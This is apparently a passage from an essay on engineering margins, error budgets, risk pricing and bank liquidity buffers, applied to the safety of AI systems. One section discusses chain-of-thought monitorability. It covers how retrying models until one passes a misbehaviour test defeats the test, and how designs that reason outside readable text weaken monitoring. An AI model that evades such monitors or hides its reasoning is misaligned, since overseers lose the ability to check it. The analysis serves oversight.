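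Many companies have no such owner for their margins. Eckert, Isaksson and Earl (2019), in *Design margins*, point out that a margin can be deliberate or a by-product of other design decisions. They divide it into buffer, which covers uncertainty, and excess, which is the remaining capacity. A designer can safely use the excess, at least for the component itself, but needs to know how much of the margin is excess.

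That information is often missing. *Design margins in industrial practice*, a study at a truck manufacturer by Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues, found that people did not disclose why they had added a margin or how large it was. Margins saved the company design time, because existing parts could often meet new requirements without changes. But each reuse presumably leaves less margin for the next, and nobody tracks the loss.

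Secrecy also produces too much margin. If a customer adds 20% to a requirement, the system designer adds 15% and the component designer adds 10%, the component ends up 52% larger than necessary (1.20 × 1.15 × 1.10 = 1.518). Jones, Eckert and Gericke studied a hospital whose upgraded boilers had far more capacity than it needed, and concluded that people had probably added margins out of habit.

A useful record of slack would give the amount, the purpose, the owner and the event that should prompt a review. The service's record could list 30 ms for slow checks, with the release manager as owner and a review whenever the checker changes. The buffer rule can help set the amount.

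Each of Google's error budgets has an owner and is used mainly to decide when developers may release new software. If a service must answer 99.999% of requests successfully each quarter, its budget is the remaining 0.001%, and a fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests to fail uses a fifth of it. A monitoring system measures the failures, so neither the developers nor the reliability engineers can argue about the figure. Failures caused by network outages count too, although no developer causes the outages. Once failures have used up the budget, releases stop while engineers make the service more reliable. Google reports that developers whose budget is running low ask for more testing themselves.

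A budget limits only the failures it counts. Under the Azure rule described earlier, an unfiltered answer carries the usual success code, so a budget based on success codes would show no loss. The 160 ms service would need a separate budget for unchecked answers. Google also lets teams loosen the target if they can't launch enough features. That may be sensible for a video site, but if the target protects people from harm, loosening it uses up the slack the budget was meant to keep.

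### Prices

A firm can also charge teams for the slack their components need. Bigtable is a Google storage system. Teams that serve live requests want its queues empty so that every request gets an immediate answer, while teams that analyse data in bulk want the queues never to be empty so that the machines never idle. Google offers them separate clusters. The bulk clusters run nearly full and may cost only 10% to 50% as much as the fast ones, which have plenty of spare capacity. Because the teams see the difference in cost, each has a reason to choose the cheapest service that meets its needs.

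This works because a team that buys too little slack suffers for it. In the 160 ms service, the writing team doesn't bear the harm, so the firm would have to estimate it and charge the team. Suppose the service sends a million answers a day, one check in 200 is slow, and each answer that goes out unchecked does $1 of harm on average. A writing time above 70 ms would then cost the team $5,000 a day. If the new model is worth $3,000 a day, the team will look for a faster one. But if the firm puts the harm at 10 cents per unchecked answer, the charge is $500 a day, and the team will pay it and release the model.

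The charge should also jump at the contract's 70 ms limit instead of rising gradually. If slow checks always take 90 ms, a writing time of 71 ms is as harmful as one of 95 ms. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when harm rises steeply and the cost of avoiding it is uncertain, a fixed limit tends to work better than a price.

Rare losses are much harder to price. Ten years without an accident are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual probability anywhere between zero and 26%. If the accident would cost $100 million, the right charge could be anywhere from nothing to $26 million a year.

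Professional investors can miss such a risk altogether. In *Misdiagnosing Bank Capital Problems*, an exchange between Goodhart, Bulow and Klemperer (2021), the economist Charles Goodhart notes that the City of London did normal business with Britain's future enemies almost until war broke out in 1914. Despite earlier scares, he finds virtually no evidence that financiers charged extra for the risk of war. Similarly, if nobody knows that one component relies on another, nobody will put any value on the slack between them.

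### Signals that nobody optimizes

A readable chain of thought stays informative only while nobody optimizes against it, so a reserve of milliseconds or kilograms can't protect it. Developers can instead make it a *reserved signal*, which means that no reward depends on it and they don't keep trying new versions of a model until one scores well on it.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose every version of a model would misbehave and a test catches this 90% of the time, so each version has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer discards each version that fails and trains another, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%, assuming the results are independent. A pass on the tenth attempt is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour, even though nobody trained the model on the test. After a failure, it is better to look for the cause, fix it, and confirm the fix with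 a test the developer has not yet used.

OpenAI has kept its policy of not grading reasoning during reinforcement learning, despite the accidental grading it disclosed in May 2026. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, it wrote that it still aims to follow this policy and is working on better internal processes. In November OpenAI called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are its arguments that its systems are safe enough. A drawback of the policy is that it rules out even the light pressure on reasoning that can improve a model.

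"Aims to avoid" is an intention rather than a guarantee, and it covers only one way to lose the signal. A developer can leave the reasoning ungraded and still build a model that does less of its thinking in text. A September 2026 TechCrunch story, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), reported that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. That paper, by Korbak and colleagues, also recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, but a developer can do that and still go ahead with a change that reduces it.

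Another approach is to train for readability directly. The extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar propose also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. But a developer who uses it makes informative reasoning a training target, and then needs a separate measure, not used in training, to check whether the reasoning is really informative.

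### Does declaring slack make people spend it?

Engineers may have a good reason to hide their margins. If a manager's records show 150 kg of spare mass, a scientist will soon ask to use it for another instrument. People may also take less care once they know a backup exists.

Bank capital and liquidity allow a rough comparison between a reserve with an agreed minimum and one without. In the 1980s the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed on a standard for capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, but failed to agree on one for liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay out cash at short notice. According to Goodhart (2007), in *Liquidity Risk Management*, banks' capital ratios then stopped falling and rose, while their liquidity kept declining. British clearing banks typically held 30% of their assets in liquid form in the 1950s, but about 1% by 2007, because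 they expected the central bank to supply cash in a crisis.

The reserve that disappeared was the one without an agreed minimum. Capital and liquidity also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the lack of a standard caused the loss.

### The last taxi

The opposite danger is a reserve that nobody is allowed to use. Goodhart tells a story about a traveller who reaches a railway station late at night and sees a taxi. The driver can't take him, because a local bylaw requires one taxi to be ready at the station at all times. Goodhart concludes that "required liquidity is not true, usable liquidity".

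Regulators later introduced the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a large bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the outflows expected in a 30-day crisis. *The Last Taxi* (Darst, Gurrieri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether American banks could use these assets in March 2020, when firms rushed to draw on their credit lines. Some banks had to meet a ratio of 100% and others only 85% or 70%, so the researchers could separate a bank's total liquidity from its room above its required minimum.

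Banks with more room above the minimum provided 10.5% more credit to firms with large unused credit lines, while a high ratio alone made no difference. The banks evidently treated the required part as unusable. The effect had disappeared by the following quarter, and the sample contained only 29 banking groups. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) finds limited evidence that reluctance to use liquidity reduced lending in the pandemic, since central banks quickly relieved the pressure.

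The evidence on capital is stronger. Several studies found that lending grew more slowly during the pandemic at banks close to their capital thresholds, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision concludes that temporarily lower requirements helped banks to keep lending. But permission to use a reserve may not be enough. Abad and Garcia Pascual (2022) calculate that drawing on its capital buffers rarely makes economic sense for a bank, because investors, expecting it to rebuild them, mark down its shares.

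Slack can be useful even if it is never used, like a taxi that never leaves the station. Depositors often rush to withdraw money because they fear that others will do so first. Darst and colleagues describe a theory in which a permanent reserve prevents such a run by removing the reason for the fear, so it works best if the bank never touches it. But slow checks need to use their 30 ms every time they occur, so a rule for that slack has to reserve it for them and stop better writing from using it. The bylaw that kept a taxi at the station didn't specify which passengers it was for.

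British regulators want banks to have reserves they can use in practice. In *Bufferati* (2022), Sam Woods, then in charge of bank supervision at the Bank of England, proposed a single large buffer above a low minimum. A bank that dipped into the buffer would need a plan to rebuild it but would face no automatic penalty, because banks cut lending to avoid such penalties. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), the Bank of England adopts a single releasable buffer as a long-term goal. It also accepts that rebuilding may take several years, since a bank that expected to have to refill its buffer quickly would be reluctant to use it.

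Supervisors who rely on judgement may be too lenient. Goodhart prefers principles to fixed minimums, but says that any fixed minimum needs sanctions that become tougher the further a bank falls below it. An engineering team could similarly require an explanation and a repair within a week for a writing time of 72 ms, but block the release for one of 95 ms.

### Who can refuse a change

These arrangements work only if somebody can stop a release. That person shouldn't belong to the writing team, which gains from the new model, or have a bonus that depends on launch dates. The checking team knows what it needs, but it might block harmless improvements if it could veto anything it disliked. It seems best to give the power to whoever is accountable for unchecked answers, and to limit it to changes that break a declared guarantee. A senior manager could still overrule a refusal, but should have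 to put the decision and the risk in writing so that the reliance doesn't go unrecorded again.

The people who protect slack need real power to refuse a change. Google says that developers police themselves only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches. Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book* records the warning that developers may not accept a halt to launches for the rest of a quarter without strong support from management. The expert testers who thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off could say so but could not block its launch. A gradual rollout, such as the one Anthropic promised after the problems with Claude Code, gives people a second chance to refuse if the harm shows up early.

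Competition weakens this power. Suppose two AI developers can each adopt a design that makes their models more capable but their models' reasoning less readable. A developer that adopts it alone takes business worth 5 units from its rival. Each adoption also raises the expected cost of accidents by 3 units for both firms. If only one firm adopts the design, it gains 2 units and its rival loses 8. If both do, neither wins any business and each loses 6. Whatever its rival does, a firm is 2 units worse off if its manager refuses the design. A rule barring both firms from adopting it would save each 6 units.

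This is one reason bank supervisors negotiate internationally, and Woods insists that even his simpler system would need strong common standards. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI capabilities must not advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI. If only one developer accepts this argument, it may lose customers to competitors that don't.

Competition can preserve slack that is visible to customers. Google typically promises business customers that a service such as Gmail will be available 99.9% of the time, with contractual penalties if it isn't, and keeps a stricter internal target to give itself a margin. Those customers notice an outage at once, but they can't tell that a model's reasoning has become less informative unless someone outside the company measures it and publishes the result, as AISI did in December 2026.
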